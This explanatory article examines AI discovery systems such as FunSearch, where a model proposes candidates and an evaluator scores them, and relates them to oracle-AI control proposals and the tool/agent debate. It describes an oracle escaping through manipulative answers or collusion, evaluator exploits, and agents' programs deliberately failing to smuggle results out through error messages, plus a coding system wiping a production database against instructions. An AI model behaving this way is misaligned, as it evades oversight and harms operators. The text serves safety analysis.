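# AI discovery systems in which the model proposes and only an evaluator acts

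## How a model's output can reach the world

AI discovery systems use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to look for new algorithms, mathematical constructions, scientific hypotheses or materials. An early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. Its language model wrote short programs, and an automatic procedure ran them and kept the best. The system produced new results on an open problem in mathematics. Many later systems follow the same plan. Others also let the model search the web, run its own experiments, edit files or operate laboratory machines.

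The two designs differ in how the model's output can affect anything outside the model. A language model produces text, which does nothing until a person or machine reads or runs it. The effect of a discovery system's output therefore depends on what reads or runs the text and what that reader or machine can do.

### Generator, evaluator and loop

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible output. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, write this as π_θ(y | x), the probability of output y given prompt x, where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A computer draws an output from this distribution piece by piece, so the same prompt can yield different outputs. The model retains nothing between draws, so it can take account of an earlier attempt only if something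 copies that attempt into the new prompt.

A frozen model keeps the same weights while the system runs. Its outputs still vary because each new prompt gives a new distribution over outputs.

In generate-and-verify, a frozen or trainable model, called the generator, proposes candidate programs, constructions, hypotheses or designs. An evaluator runs or checks each candidate and scores it, and only high-scoring candidates are kept. The evaluator can be a test program, a proof checker, a human expert or a physical experiment.

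Several research groups have used online bin packing as a small example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, the generator writes only one function. The function takes the new item's size and the space left in each bin, and returns a score for each bin. Fixed code then puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

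The search starts from a standard rule called best fit, which picks the fullest bin that still has room. Suppose bins hold 150 units, items range from 20 to 100, and an item of 40 arrives when two open bins have 55 and 90 units left. Best fit picks the first bin, leaving 15 units that no later item can use. A candidate rule might pick the second bin, which leaves 50. The evaluator tries each candidate on many sequences of items and counts the bins. It usually measures the excess over a lower bound on the number of bins that any packing would need, even one made with all the items known in advance. On a public set of test sequences called OR1, best fit uses 5.8% more bins than the bound, and the function that FunSearch found uses 5.3% more.

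### Execution, feedback, adoption and training

A score-only system is one in which the generator's output has effects only through what the evaluator does with it. That still leaves up to four routes for those effects.

The most direct route is execution. The evaluator has to run the packing function to score it, and a function in an ordinary programming language can do whatever the computer lets the running process do. Anything a candidate causes while it runs, apart from its score, is a side effect, such as writing a file, opening a network connection or tying up a processor for hours. Romera-Paredes and colleagues set limits on time and memory and discarded programs that broke them. A stronger precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain side effects. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, ran their packing programs as ordinary processes without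 an operating-system sandbox, relying on rules about file access and an audit after the runs. They noticed one mild side effect. Four of the 90 final programs in their packing and job-scheduling experiments tuned their own parameters while loading, up to a time limit, so their scores depended on how busy the machine was. For later runs on a different task, they added a check that rejects candidates that import anything beyond two mathematical libraries or call file functions. A packing function needs only arithmetic, so this kind of check restricts the search very little.

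Feedback is the information from earlier candidates and scores that is added to the generator's prompt. In FunSearch the prompt contains two earlier packing functions, the lower-scoring one first, and the header of a third for the model to complete. The model's output therefore shapes its later input, in a form that the designers chose. Peng and colleagues used a wider channel that also returned the error text from failed evaluations. Their audit of 90 runs found two, both on packing, in which the model wrote programs that did extra calculations during evaluation and then deliberately failed so that the error messages would contain the results. Neither run extracted the hidden test sequences. But both used a configuration from which the researchers had deliberately removed the tool for running experiments, and the model had built a crude substitute from execution and feedback. The group has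 since cut the returned text to little more than the type of error and its location.

Adoption happens when people take the winning candidate and use it. In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) mention loading containers and assigning computing jobs in data centres as uses of bin packing, and they count it as an advantage that the winning code is easy to inspect and deploy. Once a data centre installs the packing function, it handles every arriving job, outside any sandbox, for as long as the operator keeps it. The benefits of a score-only system come through adoption, so nobody would build one whose results could not be used. A designer can, however, add a human gate, which requires a person to approve a candidate before anyone tests or uses it in the real world.

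The person who decides whether to use a result needs to know what its score supports. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, a conceptual paper, Li (2026) argues that a good result from a program-searching system shows that the candidate meets the stated test, but does not by itself support a broader scientific claim. For the packing function, the test shows that it used few bins on simulated sequences of a certain kind. It does not show how the function would handle fragile goods or jobs that arrive in bursts.

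A model's output can also have effects through training, unless the weights are frozen. Surina and colleagues tested such training on bin packing and two other problems. At intervals during the search, they paired higher-scoring and lower-scoring outputs from the same prompt and adjusted the weights to make the better output in each pair more likely. They compared this method with a FunSearch-style search that left the weights unchanged, using three small models and averaging ten runs for each result. The fifty best programs scored higher with training in every comparison, though gains among the very best programs took careful tuning.

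Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, give the difference in symbols. At each step i the generator draws an output

a_i ~ π_θ(· | d, s_i, c_i)

where d describes the problem, s_i is an earlier solution and c_i is any further context. With frozen weights, experience can change only s_i and c_i. With training, each step also replaces the weights:

θ_{i+1} = train(θ_i, (d, s_i, c_i, a_i, r_i))

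where r_i is the score. Their objective gives extra weight to the highest-scoring outputs, since a discovery needs one excellent solution and the average hardly matters. A run of 50 training steps with 512 outputs each cost about $500.

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores highly because of a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the task. If the generator is frozen, an exploit can win the search and appear in later prompts, but its influence ends when someone clears them. If the generator is trained on the scores, its weights shift toward producing more exploits. This matters less if the weights are discarded afterwards, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues could do because they train for a single problem and want only the solution. A model meant for reuse would carry the shift into its next task.

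A description of a system as "frozen" should say which model is frozen, because a system can contain several. *HarnessTTT* (2026) places FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve in a family of systems that keep the model frozen and revise something outside it. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a method that splits the generator into two models. A large frozen model writes the solutions, while a small model proposes what to change and keeps learning from the scores. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), the model's weights stay fixed and a growing external memory of past attempts guides the search. The aim is to match weight training at lower cost. Feedback stored in this memory does much of what training would do, but the memory can be erased without changing the model.

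### Action, the route that an agent adds

An agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions toward a goal and sees their results. Lv, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AHD Agent* that most earlier systems for designing packing rules and similar heuristics use language models as "passive generators within fixed workflows". In their system, by contrast, the model decides at each turn whether to submit a candidate, call a tool or finish.

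An agent's affordances are the actions its environment makes possible, such as opening a web page or starting a robot. Gibson defined the term in 1977, and *What can I do here?* (2020) builds on his definition to study affordances in machine learning. Lv and colleagues give their agent very few affordances. Its tools can read the practice problems and compare a new program's structure with earlier attempts, but they can't change anything. Peng and colleagues give their agent more. It writes and runs arbitrary analysis scripts, up to ten between submissions, and decides when to submit.

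On the packing task, one of these agents first generated 400 practice sequences and measured where best fit wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would eventually waste. It wrote a function that scores each bin by U(L) − U(L − s) for an item of size s, which favours the placement that most reduces expected waste. It tuned the function on its practice sequences before submitting it, and that single submission cut the excess on the hidden test from 6.6% to 5.4%. A score-only generator could have written the same function, but it would have had to guess the shape of U from scores.

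Over full runs with three language models, the average excess on OR1 was between 2.9% and 4.1%. Without the experiment tool it was between 5.0% and 5.6%, as it was for OpenEvolve, an open-source generate-and-verify system. The version without the tool still worked somewhat like an agent, since it kept a running conversation, edited files and chose when to submit. These abilities gave it no significant advantage over OpenEvolve, so the improvement came from the experiment tool alone, which let the model run code between submissions. Experiments made each run several times as expensive, and the group did not test whether the version without them would catch up if the same money were spent on more submissions.

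An agent does not always do better than a fixed workflow. When Lv and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as their agent, it did worse on all four routing tasks than Evolution of Heuristics, a fixed workflow using the same model. However, the agent called the evaluator only 5 to 12 times, compared with 100 for the workflow. A much smaller model that they had trained for the job did far better than GPT-4o on the same tasks. Its output could have effects through both training and action, since the training reward was the score of the agent's final heuristic.

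### Affordances, goals and checks

People often conflate three properties when they call a score-only system safe because it "just generates text" or because "everything is verified". A system can have some of these properties without the others.

A model's affordances depend on what it is connected to. Peng and colleagues ran the same three models in OpenEvolve, where they could only write candidates, and in their own system, where they could also run experiments. Instructions do not remove affordances. Peng and colleagues told their agents to stay inside a working directory, but the operating system did not enforce this. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites a case in which a coding system wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Denying the system write access to the database would have prevented this.

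It is much harder to establish that the model has no goals. Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw their generator as a source of varied programs with an occasional interesting idea, and said it made little use of the problem's context. On that view, packing improves because the loop keeps high-scoring programs and discards the rest, and the model itself has no goals. That may well be right for the model they used in 2023, but it does not follow from the design. A generator with goals could pursue them through what it wrote into a candidate, if the candidate later ran or somebody adopted it. A model with no goals can also be dangerous if it is connected to a command line, because it can delete files by mistake.

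An evaluator checks only what passes through it, and only for what it measures. A packing evaluator counts bins, so it would give a high score to a function that packed well but also copied the operator's files somewhere else. In a score-only system, every candidate at least receives a score. In the system of Peng and colleagues, the evaluator scores submissions, but the analysis scripts run unscored, so the group had to check them for misconduct afterwards by reading the logs.

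This raises two questions about any discovery system whose model only writes candidates. The first is how much of the system's safety comes from closing the action route, since execution, feedback and adoption stay open and can partly substitute for it, as the error messages showed. The second is whether the route will stay closed, since adding one tool cut the packing excess from above 5% to between 3% and 4%, for a few dollars a run.

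## Oracle AI: early proposals for an AI that only answers

By 2012, philosophers and programmers were already debating how people could control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if its goals turned out to be flawed. One suggestion was to let it only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design, which they called Oracle AI, and criticised various methods of controlling it. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

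### A box with one opening

The basic restriction is to box the AI, giving it no network connection, no machinery and only one channel for its answers. Even a perfect box leaves that channel open, and the people who read the answers can act on them or let the AI out. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) draws on the 2012 paper to list ways this could go wrong. A capable oracle might feign good intentions, bribe or blackmail its readers, or give answers whose effects eventually lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle's player won release surprisingly often. Games between people are weak evidence about a machine, but they do suggest that a supervisor who knows the danger can still give in.

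In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the oracle with three other types of AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives his definitions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly toward long-range objectives. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals. Given a warehouse to pack, an oracle would describe a good arrangement, a genie would move the boxes, and a sovereign would run the warehouse from then on. A tool would display possible arrangements with their scores.

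Bostrom thought that each type could more or less imitate the others. If an operator carries out every plan an oracle returns, the two together act as a genie. The types therefore differ mainly in how people can control them, and the oracle has some advantages here. If a genie would have to be physically confined anyway, people might as well ask it for blueprints and give it no machinery to build them. People can also restrict an oracle's answers. *From Superinelligence*, one reader's notes on Bostrom's book, lists oracles that cover only a single field such as mathematics, give only yes-or-no answers or probabilities, or refuse to answer when they predict a disastrous result.

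According to the same notes, an oracle that nobody trusts can still be useful if its answers are hard to find but easy to verify. This applies directly to discovery systems. For example, finding a better packing rule takes a long search, but a test program can quickly count the bins it uses.

Bostrom's main concern about a working oracle was the people who would use it. It could give its operator enormous power, and it would do little to protect anyone from foolish questions or foolish use of the answers. Partly for this reason, he did not think the oracle was obviously the safest of the four types of AI he compared.

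### Rewarding only the unread answer

Nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that one of an oracle's possible outputs o_1, o_2, ..., o_n, which they called e, would eventually cause its release. They modelled the oracle as choosing whichever output earns the most reward, and they gave release the highest possible reward. Any competent oracle in this model outputs e, whatever the question.

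The designers could switch the oracle off before anyone reads the answer. Release would then earn it nothing, but neither would a good answer, so it would have no reason to give one. The counterfactual oracle gets around this with a rare random event called an erasure. In most episodes the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and only then do people read its answer. In an erasure nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits to see what happens in the world, and pays a reward according to how accurate the answer was. The reward is

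R = I_E · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity that the question asks about, o is the answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The most familiar one is −(F − o)². Suppose that a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. An answer of 6 is off by 2 either way and scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8.

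Because of the factor I_E, only erasures affect the reward, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that an erasure happens. Nobody reads o during an erasure, so o cannot influence F:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E)

The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Making erasures rarer reduces the expected reward of every answer by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. The oracle no longer has an incentive to output e, because its reward is already fixed at zero whenever a person reads the answer.

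Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If investors and customers see one, the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. Company 20 would therefore earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, but 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle publicly forecast 6.

They trained a small neural network only on erasures. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not on published forecasts, because it was predicting what would have happened if no forecast had been published. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would have settled on 10.5 for company 20 instead, because under the same rule, publishing that forecast produces a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up that accuracy to remove the incentive to shape events. The experiment shows that the arithmetic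 works, but it does not test safety, because the network had no way to escape and no readers to persuade.

The design is also limited to questions that an automatic system can settle without anyone having read the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, someone has to give it to patients even in the episodes where the answer stays hidden, because otherwise there is no outcome to score the answer against. People must also avoid asking a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its best answer would then be a forecast of a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. People need E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F in a world where both answers stay unread. The whole argument assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic system that assigns the reward.

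The hidden answers are another drawback, which a later design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids by making erasures happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning. The paper also gives a good reason to want an oracle that ignores its own influence. People ask about future risks because they hope to prevent them, so the most useful warning is one that turns out false because people acted on it. An oracle rewarded for being right about the actual future would have reason to avoid such warnings.

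### Choosing from a short list

The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the low-bandwidth oracle, removes the AI's means of escape but not its incentive. The oracle must choose its answer from a list, and the designers make sure that nothing on the list is dangerous. In the extreme case, the list contains only yes and no. For more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones.

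People always read these answers, so the reward can depend on what happens next. Suppose the question is which of the companies in L will have the best-performing stock over the coming week. The reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 32 companies, the best choice earns 1, the worst earns 0 and the tenth best earns about 0.71. The check can also be a matter of taste. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another picked at random, and then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice seemed to turn out.

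An oracle of this kind can still make its own answer come true. If investors buy whichever stock it names, naming a stock raises its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restricted the design to questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could spread a harmful message over several answers, each harmless alone.

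The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before requesting the second. If they can only check the full answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message, and both would share the reward for getting out. The short list of answers therefore limits the design to questions that break into small parts that can be checked separately. The counterfactual oracle does not limit the length of answers in this way.

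### The argument over tools

Both designs treat the oracle as an agent that would escape if it could. Karnofsky (2012) questioned that premise in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his main complaints was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

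Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user the calculation, including what A would lead to along the way and which other actions also scored well. Since the tool isn't instructed to make P large in the world, Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe it as wanting anything. He accepted that it might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He believed that programmers could separate the two steps in most software, and probably in a very advanced AI as well.

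He also answered the objection that an AI able to improve itself must be an agent, replying that people could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. Others worried that a tool would need to act to gather data. He thought it could instead recommend what data to collect and why, and that people could gradually stop reviewing such proposals in areas where review had proved unnecessary. A third group expected someone to build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the remedy was security against such people.

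Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later that year. He argued that the instruction to show the user a plan hides most of the difficulty, because a plan for a hard problem may be too complicated to follow. A chess computer can justify a move only with a search tree of billions of positions, and nobody can confirm by inspection that a proposed DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The programmers would have to give the system some criterion for a good explanation, and it would then choose its words for their effect on the user. If the criterion were how well things turned out, the system could choose a false statement that led the user to a good outcome. If it were the user's happiness, the system might advise the user to take drugs.

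The dispute also concerned where goals come from. *Superintelligence 15* quotes an older argument by Yudkowsky that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, since finding a good answer among all possible answers itself takes optimisation. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky added that a planner for hard problems cannot try every action (even Google Maps does not check every route), so its suggestions depend on its search method as well as on P.

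Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally stops at advice. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person would be too slow or add too little. Gwern Branwen later developed this observation into an economic argument that agents will displace tools. But Yudkowsky's examples involve fast, routine decisions, and a route planner still leaves the decision to the driver. The examples show that people sometimes remove the human step, but not how often they would do so where a mistake could be catastrophic.

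### Services with bounds

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the assumption that a very capable AI would resemble a single mind. He began with how developers make AI systems, through research and development aimed at particular tasks, and called the products services. According to Lee's summary in a student paper, *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021), a service delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is a translation service, which could surpass human translators without becoming dangerous, even if it drew on broad knowledge of the world.

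One of these services would be developing new services. A growing collection of them could therefore become as general as any single agent, while no part of it pursued goals beyond its task. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, he said that agents would be among the products of such a system, not its centre.

His report also discusses the oracle's incentive to manipulate. If developers optimise an adviser for the results that follow its advice, it can do better by steering the client's decision. If they instead optimise it to predict what would happen if the client took each option, it gains nothing by changing the client's mind. Such an adviser could list several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to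 people for the wrong reasons. He was less worried than Armstrong and O'Rourke about collusion between oracles, which he thought was fragile and easy to disrupt. Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case model cannot settle that disagreement, because it assumes the oracles have whatever ability they would need to collude.

He acknowledged that services could help people build dangerous agents, give malicious users new abilities, and produce addictive applications, and he called for more study of the conditions in which agent-like behaviour might emerge. He was more confident that general agents offer no compelling value over services and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He may be right about strategic decisions, but handing over smaller ones can improve results. When Peng and colleagues let a model decide which experiments to run between submissions,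 it found better packing rules than a fixed workflow did.

### From answers to candidates

A score-only system such as FunSearch comes close to Drexler's idea of a service because it works on one problem, within limits on time and memory, and returns a program. It also resembles the low-bandwidth oracle, since very little of what the generator produces can influence a person directly. In bin packing, for example, each candidate goes first to a program that counts bins, and a flattering or threatening comment in the code does not change the count. The concern that an AI could persuade its reader therefore does not apply at this stage, but it still applies in full wherever a person or another language model does the scoring.

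The worry about self-fulfilling answers mostly does not apply here either. A packing function gets the same score on stored test sequences whether or not anybody publishes it, so the evaluator does for every candidate what the automatic system does in an erasure. The worry would return if an operator scored candidates on live traffic, because customers might adapt their orders to a packing rule, and the rule would then help create the conditions in which it scored well.

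Designers can check 32 permitted answers for safety in advance, but they cannot do the same for every function 500 characters long, because such a function carries thousands of bits and there are too many to list. They can instead restrict the language in which the generator writes. The import check that Peng and colleagues added does this, defining the permitted answers by a rule instead of a list. A program that has to read files or use a network cannot work under such a rule.

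A larger difference is that in a discovery system, a machine runs the answer. An oracle's answer has no effect until a reader acts on it, so hiding it makes it harmless. Hiding a candidate program does not, because the evaluator has already run it. People never read most of the candidates in a long search, so a harmful program would not need to persuade anybody. The early proposals confined the AI and had a careful person read its output. A score-only system needs to confine each candidate while it runs, because human review after the search comes too late to stop side effects.

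A frozen generator also lacks the motive that Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, at least in its original form. Their oracle receives a reward and gets the largest one by escaping. A frozen generator receives no reward while the system runs, even if people read or believe its output. This advantage depends on how the model was trained. Developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards pleasing readers, and such a model may keep habits learned that way in its new task.

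Surina and colleagues and Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on scores, which brings the reward back. Their evaluators did not reward escape, but an evaluator exploit closely resembles the escape output e because it too can earn a top score without a useful answer. Yudkowsky's point about optimisation applies even to a frozen generator, whether or not anything in the system has a goal. Selection happens in the loop, so it can favour a harmful candidate that the generator had no tendency to seek.

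Generate-and-verify deliberately breaks the rule that each answer should stand alone. Scoring every candidate before requesting the next one satisfies the condition for using several low-bandwidth oracles safely, but the feedback lets later candidates build on earlier ones. Peng and colleagues found deliberately failing programs, which show how a series of submissions can do what no single submission could.

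Score-only systems support one of Karnofsky's points in the tool debate, that software can search for an action, stop before executing it, and still produce valuable results. They also avoid much of Yudkowsky's objection about explanations, because the user can rely on a measured score instead of trusting the generator. This works for bin packing, where a computer can settle the question. It works for the DNA sequence only after someone makes the protein and tests it, and it does not work for broad claims that no test can settle. Yoshua Bengio's more recent Scientist AI proposal addresses such claims with a non-agentic model whose statements about the world people would need to be able to trust.

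Bostrom's worry about the operator applies equally to these systems. An evaluator can score poisons as readily as packing rules, and a search that rewarded toxicity would return toxic molecules even if the model never escaped or deceived anyone and the sandbox had no flaws.

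## FunSearch: a frozen model, a score and a database of programs

FunSearch is the simplest of the well-known score-only systems. Its generator writes one short function at a time, has no tools, and keeps the same weights throughout the search. Its prompts contain very little information about how earlier functions performed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues still used it to beat the best known answers to an open problem in mathematics, so it is a good case for studying what such a restricted design can guarantee.

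### The specification

To set up a search, the user writes a short Python file called the specification. It contains a fixed program called the skeleton, an evaluate function that scores a solution, and a first version of the one function that the generator will rewrite.

The paper's main example is the cap set problem. Its points are all the lists of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3, and a cap set is a collection of points that contains no such line. For n = 2 there are nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 8 there are 6,561 points and far too many combinations to try. The largest cap set known for n = 8 before FunSearch had 496 points and came from a complicated combination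 of cap sets for smaller n.

The skeleton for this problem builds a cap set greedily. It calls a priority function on every point, sorts the points from highest to lowest priority, and works down the list, adding each point that does not complete a line with two points already in the set. The evaluate function checks the finished set and returns its size. The generator writes only the priority function, which takes a point and the number n and returns the point's priority as a number.

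The first version of that function returns zero for every point, so sorting has no effect. If the list starts in numerical order, the greedy procedure then keeps exactly the points whose digits are all 0 or 1, because any point containing a 2 completes a line with two points already in the set. That gives 2⁸ = 256 points in eight dimensions. Any improvement on 256 has to come from sorting the list differently.

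A fixed skeleton rules out many possible programs, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that it improved the results, because the generator wrote only the difficult part and could not break the rest. The skeleton also rejects every point that would complete a line, whatever numbers the priority function returns, so a bad function produces a small but valid cap set. The skeleton does not prevent side effects from running the function, so the evaluator still needs a sandbox.

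### The database

Functions that run correctly go into a database divided into ten groups called islands. Each island starts with the user's first version and evolves separately. Every four hours, the system empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each one with the best function from a surviving island. This replaces searches that are stuck with better ones, whereas a single search can spend days on variations of one mediocre idea.

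Within an island, functions with identical scores on every test input form a cluster. The system chooses cluster i with probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the cluster's overall score and T is a number called the temperature. T starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero while the island collects 30,000 functions, then returns to 0.1. Such a low temperature makes the choice very steep. Even at the start of the cycle, a cluster that scores one higher than another is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. Prompts therefore draw mostly on the top of each island, with a mild preference for shorter functions.

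### What returns to the generator

For each prompt, the system takes two functions from one island and labels the lower-scoring one version 0 and the other version 1. It then adds the header of version 2, with a note calling it an improved version of version 1, and the generator writes the body. The generator was Codey, Google's code-writing model built on PaLM 2. The system drew four completions from each prompt, and the results in the paper took about a million completions.

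For the cap set problem, the generator receives the following.

| Information | Does it reach the generator? |
|---|---|
| A title, "Finds large cap sets", and one line on the purpose of the function | Yes, the same in every prompt |
| The names of two imported code libraries | Yes, the same in every prompt |
| The code of two earlier functions | Yes |
| Which of the two scored higher | Yes, from their order |
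| The scores themselves | No |
| The skeleton and the evaluate function | No |
| The cap sets that earlier functions built | No |
| Candidates that failed, and their error messages | No |
| Functions on other islands | No, except through the four-hourly restarts |

The evaluator therefore influences the generator only by determining which functions survive to appear in a prompt and in what order. Unlike in systems that train during the search, the scores never change the generator's weights. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, gives its generator much more feedback from evaluation.

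The deliberately failing programs that Peng and colleagues found would not work through this narrow channel, because FunSearch discards failed candidates. It also discards any candidate that calls one of the earlier versions in its prompt, so each surviving function has to work on its own.

DeepMind's published code cuts off anything the generator writes after the end of the function, but a comment inside the function can stay in the database and appear in later prompts. The comment can therefore influence later draws if the function containing it scores well. Nothing in the results suggests that Codey used comments this way.

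### Time limits and the sandbox

According to the supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave each cap set candidate 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. Bin-packing candidates got 5 minutes and 5 gigabytes, and candidates for one problem about graphs got up to 15 minutes and 64 gigabytes. A run that exceeds a limit, crashes or produces an invalid answer gets no score on that input. A candidate that gets no score on any input never enters the database.

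The main paper mentions the sandbox only in its note on code availability, as software for safely running generated code on DeepMind's internal computers. According to the supplement, the sandbox is meant to stop programs from doing unwanted things, such as connecting to the internet or using too much memory, and to end programs that run too long or never finish. The supplement doesn't explain how the sandbox works. DeepMind's public code replaces it with a stub that halts with an error until the user supplies a sandbox, so anyone who reuses the code has to decide how much protection to build. That is a sensible default, but a user can still replace the stub with a line that runs candidate programs directly.

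In the cap set specification, the candidate and the evaluate function run in one program. The sandbox separates that program from the rest of the machine but does not separate the candidate from the code that scores it. This matters little for cap sets, because anyone can check the winning set without trusting the original run. A set of 512 points contains 130,816 pairs, and the line through each pair contains exactly one other point. A laptop can quickly confirm that none of those other points is in the set.

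### What the search found

FunSearch matched the best known cap sets in dimensions three to seven. In eight dimensions it found one with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

The winning function ranks the points, so it gave the researchers more than a list of 512 points would have. They looked closer after noticing that the first 128 points in the set contained no zeros. In the code, a point's priority depended heavily on whether certain digits matched the digits in the mirrored positions. From these clues they wrote out a construction by hand, with four groups of 128 points that each follow a simple rule. It resembles the best known construction in six dimensions.

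The researchers had a similar experience with a related question, how fast the largest cap set grows as n increases. Its size grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians had proved that the constant C is between 2.2180 and 2.756. The lower bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the lower bound to 2.2184. While reading the code that generated it, the researchers noticed that the function handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three. They then confirmed that rotating the three positions within any one group left the admissible set unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to search only for sets with this symmetry, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. That is the largest improvement in twenty years, though it is still far from the upper bound.

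The table above omits some of the feedback in this second search. A person read the generator's output, drew an idea from it, and changed the program in which later candidates ran. No rule about what enters the prompt can prevent this kind of feedback, and the researchers consider it one of the method's advantages. It is slower than the automatic loop but easier to check, because a person must first understand the idea.

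The bin-packing search used simulated sequences of 120 items. The function it found also beat best fit on longer sequences. With 1,000 items, it used 2.5% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.9% for best fit. A separate search used item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems. With 100,000 such items, the excess was 0.03%, compared with 3.8% for best fit. Several of the winning functions use the fullest bin only when the item fits it almost exactly, and otherwise leave a larger gap that a later item can fill.

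### How far selection can amplify a rare output

Elementary probability limits how much danger selection can add to a generator that rarely produces anything harmful. The FunSearch paper does not make this argument, but it applies to any system of this kind. Suppose every draw comes from the same prompt, and let q be the probability that a single draw is harmful, by whatever definition the operator cares about. The system cannot return a candidate that the generator never wrote. After N draws, therefore,

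P(the winner is harmful) ≤ P(at least one draw is harmful) ≤ Nq

The second step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If q = 10⁻⁹ and N = 10⁶, the bound is 0.001.

That is a million times q, so selection can make a rare output far more likely. But the probability that the winner is harmful can be no higher than Nq, even if the evaluator rewards exactly the wrong thing. If scores had nothing to do with harm, that probability would be q, the same as for a single draw. The bound also covers side effects from running losing candidates, because Nq limits the chance that the evaluator ever runs a harmful one.

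Feedback breaks the argument because q depends on the prompt as well as on the model, and the search keeps changing the prompt. The bound then becomes a sum over draws:

P(the winner is harmful) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + ... + q_N

where q_i is the probability that draw i is harmful, averaged over the prompts that the search might have reached by then. Suppose that after the first tenth of the draws, the prompts make a harmful output 100 times likelier. The first 100,000 draws contribute 10⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.0001, and the other 900,000 contribute 9 × 10⁵ × 10⁻⁷ = 0.09. The bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.09.

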